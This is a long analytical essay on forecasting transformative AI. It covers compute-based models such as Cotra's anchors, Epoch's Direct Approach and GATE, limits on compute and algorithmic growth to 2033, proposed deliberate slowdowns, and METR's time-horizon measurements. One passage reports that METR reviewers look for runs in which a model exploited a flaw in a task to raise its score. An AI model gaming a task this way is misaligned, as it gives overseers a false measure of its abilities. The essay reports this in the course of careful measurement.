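Sarma and colleagues report that the Direct Approach, combined with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, gives a median of about 2033 for transformative AI. Epoch AI cautions in its *Direct Approach interactive model* that the output is not the authors' overall view. Its 2023 article *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gave only a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

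Disagreement about trends in investment and algorithms explains little of the scepticism towards Epoch AI's Direct Approach. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch AI's assumptions about these trends with forecasts from participants in a forecasting tournament. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, although the same participants had put the chance of that below 20%. They presumably doubted that an AI that could imitate text well enough would transform the economy.

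### Investment that responds to profits

In Cotra's model, spending follows a path fixed in advance. Real investors will spend more if early AI systems make money and less if they don't. *GATE* (2025), an economic model by Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI, includes this feedback. Investment pays for the compute to train and run AI, the AI automates more tasks, automation raises economic output, and higher output pays for more investment. The model also has adjustment costs, which make very rapid expansion expensive.

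Even for a fixed compute requirement, the date of full automation could vary greatly with how much AI earns before then. Suppose full automation needs 10^35 FLOP. If an AI trained with 10^29 FLOP can already do a tenth of all work, its earnings will help pay for the next training run. If AI earns almost nothing until it can do nearly every job, investors may give up long before training runs reach 10^35 FLOP.

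Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes optional components that weaken the loop. With these components, uncertain investors are reluctant to make large upfront investments, and competitors get some of the benefit of innovations they did not pay for. The components make the model more realistic but also more complex. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* says that GATE has over forty parameters and that its add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable. Users must still supply an estimate of the compute that full automation needs, so GATE produces scenarios rather than a single forecast.

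### Whether brain comparisons constrain the date

The choice of anchor matters much less when effective compute grows quickly. Cotra's anchors run from 10^28 FLOP (the lifetime anchor) to 10^41 FLOP (the evolution anchor). If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, developers would have reached the lifetime anchor around 2025 and would reach the evolution anchor around 2037. At 3.6-fold a year, the dates would be 2029 and 2052. The choice of anchor will therefore matter more if growth slows in the 2030s.

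This supports using the anchors only to bound timelines, as Karnofsky recommends in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Even the bounds are uncertain, since Cotra gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would need more compute than the evolution anchor.

The video game example roughly tests how well brain comparisons predict a particular skill. Effective compute passed 2 × 10^25 FLOP around 2022. GPT-6 Astra, which needs fewer moves than the median person on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, came out in 2026, when effective compute was thousands of times higher. The test is weak because developers had not spent the years in between training models on billions of hour-long games, but it gives little reason to trust a comparison with a mouse's brain to within a factor of a thousand.

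Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that a new kind of AI could make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that this had not happened by 2026 and that progress had mostly followed the scaling trends. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model, though elaborate, depended on one or two uncertain numbers. That criticism has held up better. However, Nostalgebraist focused mainly on Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, and the number that mattered most was algorithmic progress.

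### Whether imitating text implies competence

The Direct Approach relies on judges who can detect incompetence. A model could write a paper about an experiment nobody performed, and a reader might find nothing wrong with it. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, so the judge could repeat the experiment. But they assume that human judges are slower than ideal ones by a constant factor, and it is hard to see why the same factor would apply to both reading a paper and checking it in a laboratory.

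Average loss can also hide important mistakes. One wrong symbol can invalidate a long proof but barely change the average over thousands of tokens. The scaling law comes from one type of model and one dataset, yet the worked example extends it by more than ten orders of magnitude.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed ways to test the method, but nobody had carried out such tests when they published. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it, which would show how much slower people are than an ideal judge. Researchers could also use the method to predict the compute needed for human-level chess or Go and compare the prediction with the compute developers actually used.

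### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Developers now supplement imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Wiblin reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, became two to three times faster after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model, a sign that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining.

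Reinforcement learning can make a model better at mathematics while making it less like a human writer. This is a serious problem for using the Direct Approach to date human-level AI. The approach's upper bound on compute may still be valid, but it is little help in predicting when a method that needs less compute will succeed.

Cotra's formula works better here because it already covers learning by trial and error. An hour-long attempt takes 3,600 times as much computation as a one-second attempt by the same model. Cotra also listed ways to avoid this extra computation, such as having a model chain together many short steps of reasoning and then training it to reproduce the conclusion.

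In Cotra's anchors, the horizon is the time before a model gets feedback during training. A model trained on short tasks may learn to do much longer ones, so measurements of the tasks that AI can finish don't show which anchor is right. Astral Codex Ten confuses this horizon with the length of tasks models can do when it argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out because models can do tasks that take people hours but are not yet AGI.

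Both models also count only the compute used in training. A developer can get better answers from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies, so there may be no single amount of training compute that human-level AI requires. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. But Wiblin thinks extra compute at run time has contributed less to recent progress than many people believed.

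Sarma and colleagues find that the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to test the models' assumptions as rigorously as those behind climate models are tested. Cotra, who now works at METR, has turned to more direct evidence, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, discusses the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of that year. Cotra thought this was much more likely within three to five years, but could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out sooner.

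## Whether compute and algorithmic gains can keep growing until 2033

Compute-based forecasts depend on how long compute and algorithmic efficiency keep growing. Both grew very quickly up to 2026. Forecasters can partly foresee the limits on compute, but the limits on algorithmic progress are less clear, partly because algorithmic research itself uses a lot of compute.

### How fast compute has grown

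The compute used to train the largest language models has grown four to five times per year on average, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But growth paused for a long time after GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and used about ten times as much compute as earlier models. Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up* found that, of the leading models available after Grok 3 came out, only Grok 3 had used clearly more compute than GPT-4.

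Recent figures are less certain because most companies keep their training compute secret. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 models, 27 of them closed (not available for public download), and found no compute estimate for 19 of the closed models, including every one released in 2026. Outsiders have to infer such figures from indirect evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd took the price of Anthropic's Mythos, about five times higher than before, as some evidence that the model was about five times larger.

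A company's total stock of chips is easier to estimate. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined these figures with the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably used, and estimated that they were equivalent to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a standard unit. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 leads to a similar number. On this evidence, OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year, though some of it serves customers instead of training models.

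The world's stock of AI chips is larger and grows more slowly. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. Between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on how long data centres take to install new chips. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to reach a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Wiblin gives about $600 billion for the year, a large enough difference to show that such totals are rough.

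### How fast algorithms have improved

Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold annual gain in December 2025, but the range of estimates is very wide. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess, which includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold.

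Researchers use two main methods to estimate algorithmic progress. The simpler one picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Few models qualify, so a single outlier can ruin the estimate. One such calculation found that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year. The other method fits an equation relating compute, release date and capability to data from many models. One paper using this method assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption is false and that progress could therefore be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

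The choice of models matters just as much. An influential 2024 paper, also by Ho and others, used models from 2012 to 2023 and found a threefold gain each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used models from 2023 to 2025 and found a yearly gain of 16-fold to 60-fold. A commenter objects that this result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The developers of these two models are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

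For a forecast to 2033, the cause of these gains matters as much as their size. Much of the improvement probably comes from better data. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but that doesn't mean the first model to reach human level will need equally little compute.

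Other gains appear only at large scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times more efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor above 20,000, but that figure is shaky because it lies far beyond the range of the experiments. If the pattern is real, some of the progress that researchers attributed to a series of new ideas came from a few old ideas whose benefits grew with compute, and those benefits would stop growing if compute stopped growing.

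### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that cast further doubt on outsiders' compute estimates. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less. Some of these were the most capable models available. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run.

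The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26. After the disclosure he considered a quarter of that, and found he could reconcile the lower figure with Anthropic's prices by assuming a somewhat smaller model, less training data and less efficient use of chips. This suggests that price is a poor guide to training compute, since estimates that differ by a factor of four can fit the same prices.

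How much an error like this affects a forecast depends on how the forecaster uses the estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a new model used 4 × 10^26 FLOP when it really used 10^26, and has the right figure for a model from two years earlier. If the forecaster measures total progress from test scores and attributes to algorithms whatever compute growth does not explain, the total is still correct, but the algorithmic gain over those two years is underestimated by a factor of four. An estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year would then be corrected to twelvefold. The forecast date barely changes while both trends continue, but a slowdown in compute growth alone would now delay it less.

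Another approach is to multiply the compute estimate by the sixfold rate from a published study. Effective compute then comes out four times too high, but if it grows 24-fold a year, correcting the error delays the forecast by only about five months. Outsiders' mistakes about training compute therefore distort explanations of past progress more than they distort short-range forecast dates.

The disclosure also concerns only single training runs, and developers use compute for much else. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's total research compute, which they estimate mainly from its spending, so their approach is weakened little if individual runs turn out to be smaller than people thought.

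It is also hard to say how much algorithms improved during 2026, because estimates of effective compute depend on whether they are based on pretraining loss or general capability. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of the year, but improvement in the company's scores on a broad capability index had not sped up nearly as much.

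### When compute growth is likely to slow

In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and others at Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next very large model, which the company will begin training in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the largest runs then grew 4.5-fold a year, they would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the spring of 2030.

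Epoch AI's 2026 analysis finds that leading companies have increased their total compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years. Other leading developers are also expanding, so their share may stop rising sooner. Once it does, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock.

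**Chip production** is hard to speed up. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. AI compute can still triple because new chips are more powerful and manufacturers give AI a growing share of their output, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Supply was already tight in 2026. The price of renting an H100 rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although the chip was four years old and better ones were available.

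Spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year to keep the leading companies' compute growing fourfold annually once their share of total compute stops rising, even though chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. Epoch AI suggests that spending could reach $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling every year from there would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032, roughly the size of the whole US economy today. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

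Fast revenue growth makes a slowdown before 2028 less likely. Wiblin estimates that the data centres built in 2026 need to bring in about $600 billion a year to reward their investors. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for annualised revenue of more than $200 billion by December. That is well short of $600 billion, but Anthropic's annualised revenue was only $9 billion at the start of the year.

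**Power.** OpenAI expects its data centres to have a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, and capacity then grows 2.5-fold annually, OpenAI alone would need about 190 GW at the end of 2030 and 470 GW a year later. The entire United States uses roughly 500 GW on average. More efficient chips ease the problem, since OpenAI's compute grew fourfold while its power grew threefold. But growth in power use would still have to slow by about 2030, even if grid operators and builders did everything right.

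**Data.** Pablo Villalobos and others at Epoch AI projected in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. This limit now looks weaker because developers have found other training material. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring). Making synthetic data and running these environments takes compute, so a shortage of text would tighten the other limits.

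**Local opposition.** Residents who object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills can block a data centre at one site, but the developer may then build it elsewhere, so the likely effect is delay. A town's refusal matters more when developers need dozens of multi-gigawatt sites than when they need a few, which suggests that opposition will matter more towards 2030. This limit's timing is the hardest to predict because it depends on elections and permits as well as engineering.

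Together, the estimates point to a slowdown in the leading companies' compute growth between about 2028 and 2031, and give little reason to expect one sooner. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. Progress would continue after the slowdown. Epoch AI notes that even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had.

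### Effective compute in 2033

A simple calculation shows how much the slowdown could matter. If effective compute is set to 1 at the end of 2026, and training compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency sixfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and reaches about 13,800 at the start of 2030. Suppose growth in training compute falls to 1.5-fold a year from that point.

What happens to algorithms depends on how much researchers need experiments. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

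dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute available for experiments. λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. In this model, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experimental compute stopped growing, the growth rate of A would gradually fall toward zero, because the same number of experiments would produce smaller and smaller percentage gains.

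On a logarithmic scale, 1.5-fold growth is 29% as fast as fourfold growth. If growth in experimental compute slows as much as growth in training compute, the annual gain from algorithms falls from sixfold to 6^0.29, or about 1.7-fold.

| After the start of 2030 | Growth in effective compute per year | Level at the end of 2033 | Another 1,000-fold gain after the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends hold | 24-fold | 4.6 billion | Early 2032 |
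| Only compute slows | 9-fold | 91 million | Early 2033 |
| Algorithms slow too | 2.5-fold | 570,000 | Mid-2037 |

If compute growth slows but algorithmic progress does not, the 1,000-fold gain arrives only about a year late. Most of the delay that Whitfill and colleagues project comes from their assumption that researchers need more compute for experiments to find better algorithms, and the evidence for that is thin. They did compare small and large versions of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, whose algorithms hardly differed within each family, and found that the length of task a model could do rose fairly steadily with its training compute. This supports their separate assumption about the benefits of compute for a given algorithm, but it does not show how much compute researchers need to find a better one.

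Their model also leaves out research labour, which AI may soon supply in large amounts. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times as much labour with the same compute would then make progress 3.5 times as fast. Under this formula, AIs doing research could make up for much of a compute slowdown, but if compute stayed fixed, each addition to the workforce would help less than the last. After accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, whereas METR tentatively attributes 80% to it.

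The last two rows of the table are therefore better read as a range than as rival predictions. Abundant AI labour could push growth above the top row. Without it, a slowdown delays the hardest milestones most. For example, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that AI able to do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than it would if the past trend simply continued.

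### Why the chance per year falls after 2030

A slowdown lowers the chance of AGI arriving in any particular year because effective compute grows by a smaller factor that year. Suppose a forecaster has little idea how much effective compute AGI needs and assigns a 5% chance that it arrives during each further tenfold increase. When effective compute grows 24-fold a year, it rises by about 1.4 powers of ten, so the chance of arrival is about 7% a year. At 2.5-fold growth, it rises by 0.4 powers of ten, and the chance drops to 2% a year.

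This can move the median date considerably. Suppose the same forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the start of 2030. If both trends hold, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in late 2032. If compute and algorithms both slow, it reaches 50% in late 2039, seven years later. People who think AGI will probably need more compute than developers will have in 2030 should therefore expect a long wait, unless they also expect AI to take over much of the research.

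### Deliberate slowdown as a condition

Developers might also slow down on purpose. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement, listed in Wiblin's episode notes, calling for an international effort to develop tools to manage the speed of AI development. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would commit not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

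A six-week delay hardly affects a forecast for 2030. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the delay reduces it by a factor of 1.4, and the true loss would be smaller because research on algorithms can continue in the meantime. Companies can also improve their models in other ways when pretraining is limited. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

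Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. California and New York set the threshold for their safety rules at 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. backslashN considers the disclosure bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He estimates that a model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP to train with the best methods of late 2026.

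Tadepalli's analysis supports restricting research compute, which would affect experiments as well as training runs. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute without changing labour would slow software progress by about 27%. If governments enforced such a restriction for several years, it could push back the arrival of human-level AI much further than a six-week delay.

Many of the earliest forecasts assume that developers do not deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and Kokotajlo's of an Automated Coder in May 2028 both state this assumption explicitly. Cotra's biological anchors and Epoch AI's Direct Approach make it implicitly, because neither models restraint. Whitfill and colleagues include a slowdown, but only the one implied by OpenAI's spending plans. Current measurements also depend on this assumption. Anthropic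 says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures on AI-led research and the use of compute to shift if developers coordinated on pacing.

The Metaculus question on AGI has no such condition, so its forecasters should already have allowed for a possible slowdown. A conditional forecast has to be adjusted for that possibility before it can be compared with theirs. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030 without a deliberate slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks there is a one in five chance of a slowdown. The overall forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%, or 44%.

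## The length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasts based on compute and algorithmic gains still require a guess about what the resulting models will be able to do. A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measures this more directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method and found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

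A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first version had 170. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

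METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. In the original study, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, METR rates it as a one-hour task. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on estimates.

AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR runs each model several times on each task (eight times in the original study, six now) because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the task to get its score, and they correct the results.

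For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. Logistic regression finds the h and β that best fit the results.

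Suppose a model gets these results:

| Task length | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 1.8 |
| 1 hour | 65% | 0.6 |
| 4 hours | 35% | −0.6 |
| 16 hours | 14% | −1.8 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. They fall by 1.2 each time the task length quadruples, or 0.6 per doubling, so β is 0.6 if the formula uses base-2 logarithms. They reach zero midway between one hour and four hours on the logarithmic scale, so the 50% horizon is two hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Reaching that requires halving the two-hour task length 2.3 times (1.39 divided by 0.6), so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

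The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model had the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter. The gap is wider partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds less information than running it on a new one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists this correlation between runs as one of five problems that can bias estimates from repeated attempts.

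The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months, an average of 6.3 months each. The line through all the models gives a doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The two figures differ mainly because o3 was above the line, an early sign that progress had sped up.

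### The record to late 2026

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The figures below are from this suite, except GPT-2's, which is from the original.

| Model | Release year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
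| o3 | 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The doubling time depends on which models the trend line includes. In January it was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. On the old tasks, it had been 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024, so changing the suite alone made progress look faster. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two suites also share 155 tasks, so their agreement on the broad trend is not independent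 confirmation.

By spring, models were succeeding at too many of the tasks for the suite to measure their limits reliably. Finding the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires many failures on long tasks, and the suite had few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra warns against taking the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because the suite could hardly distinguish between models at that level. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

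Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Huxiu put the same model at only about 12 hours. The higher figure fits the earlier record better. Growth from 5.3 hours with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 is 2.9 doublings in ten months, or one about every 3.4 months.

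Progress has clearly been faster since 2024 than before, but the doubling time may have stopped shrinking. In August 2025 Redwood Research estimated the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, continues that decline but is longer than its January estimate of 89 days. Since the two METR figures come from different task suites, they can't show whether growth slowed during 2026.

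### Extending the trend

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one work month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to settle in and start being productive, so an AI with this horizon might also be able to learn a job's context. In 2025, their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. They noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

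Starting from 40 hours, a work month of 167 hours is 2.1 doublings away and a work year of 2,000 hours is 5.6. The table counts from September 2026 and assumes the 80% horizon is eight hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Target | Doublings | Every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 3.6 months, speeding up |
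|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month at 50% | 2.1 | 14 months (late 2027) | 7 months (spring 2027) | 7 months (spring 2027) |
| Work year at 50% | 5.6 | 39 months (end of 2029) | 20 months (May 2028) | 16 months (January 2028) |
| Work month at 80% | 4.4 | 31 months (April 2029) | 16 months (January 2028) | 13 months (October 2027) |
| Work year at 80% | 8.0 | 56 months (May 2031) | 29 months (February 2029) | 21 months (mid-2028) |

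These dates apply to software tasks like METR's and assume that nothing interrupts the trend. The compute slowdown expected between about 2028 and 2031 would come too late to affect most of the dates based on the fast rate, but it could considerably delay the work-year dates based on the old rate.

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about eight months at the fast rate and sixteen at the old one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes a similar calculation from the original data, in which the gap was two doublings, so AI would succeed 80% of the time on a given task 14 months after it could do so half the time. The gap may have widened since then, because Huxiu's figures for Astra, 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, differ by a factor of ten. The eight- and sixteen-month estimates assume a factor of five, and using ten would delay each 80% date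 by one more doubling time.

Some work needs far higher reliability. With the β of 0.6 from the worked example, a 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than a 50% horizon, so a model with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

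#### Whether growth will keep speeding up

The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if such an AI is to exist. In the speeding-up column, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, in September 2029.

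Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete might speed up. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so the second year may require few new skills. AI that helps with research could also speed up its own improvement.

The data do not show whether the bend has begun. METR found that an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Doubling times have shortened since then, which might be the start of continuing acceleration or a single change of pace after developers began training models to reason. The question does not affect the date of a work-month horizon at 50%, since the two fast columns agree on spring 2027. For a work year at 80%, they differ by eight months.

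### Clean tasks and messy work

People often read too much into METR's graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how those who share it online suggest, or say outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, a reading METR itself rejects. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

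Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If that holds for real work, messiness delays when models reach a given task length but doesn't change how fast that length grows. However, even the messiest tasks in the suite were scored automatically. METR later found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole rather than with automatic tests. In the November update, models did worse than people on tasks that required judgement.

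The recent acceleration may also cover fewer kinds of work than the long-run trend. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works well in both because a computer can check the answers, so the 3.6-month doubling time may be a poor guide to progress on work that is hard to check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest comparison with real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside the companies. Naam estimates that if the METR trend had continued, the 80% horizon would have been 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October.

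Part of this gap arises because Naam's estimate of the METR trend, which is converted from scores on a different capability scale, is high. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon on METR's tasks is probably nearer eight hours, about 40 times OpenAI's figure. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam addresses. If one request in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which greatly shortens its measured horizon. But a large gap remains after these corrections, and if real-work horizons are also growing more slowly than METR's, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend would not be enough to date the automation of real jobs.

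### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

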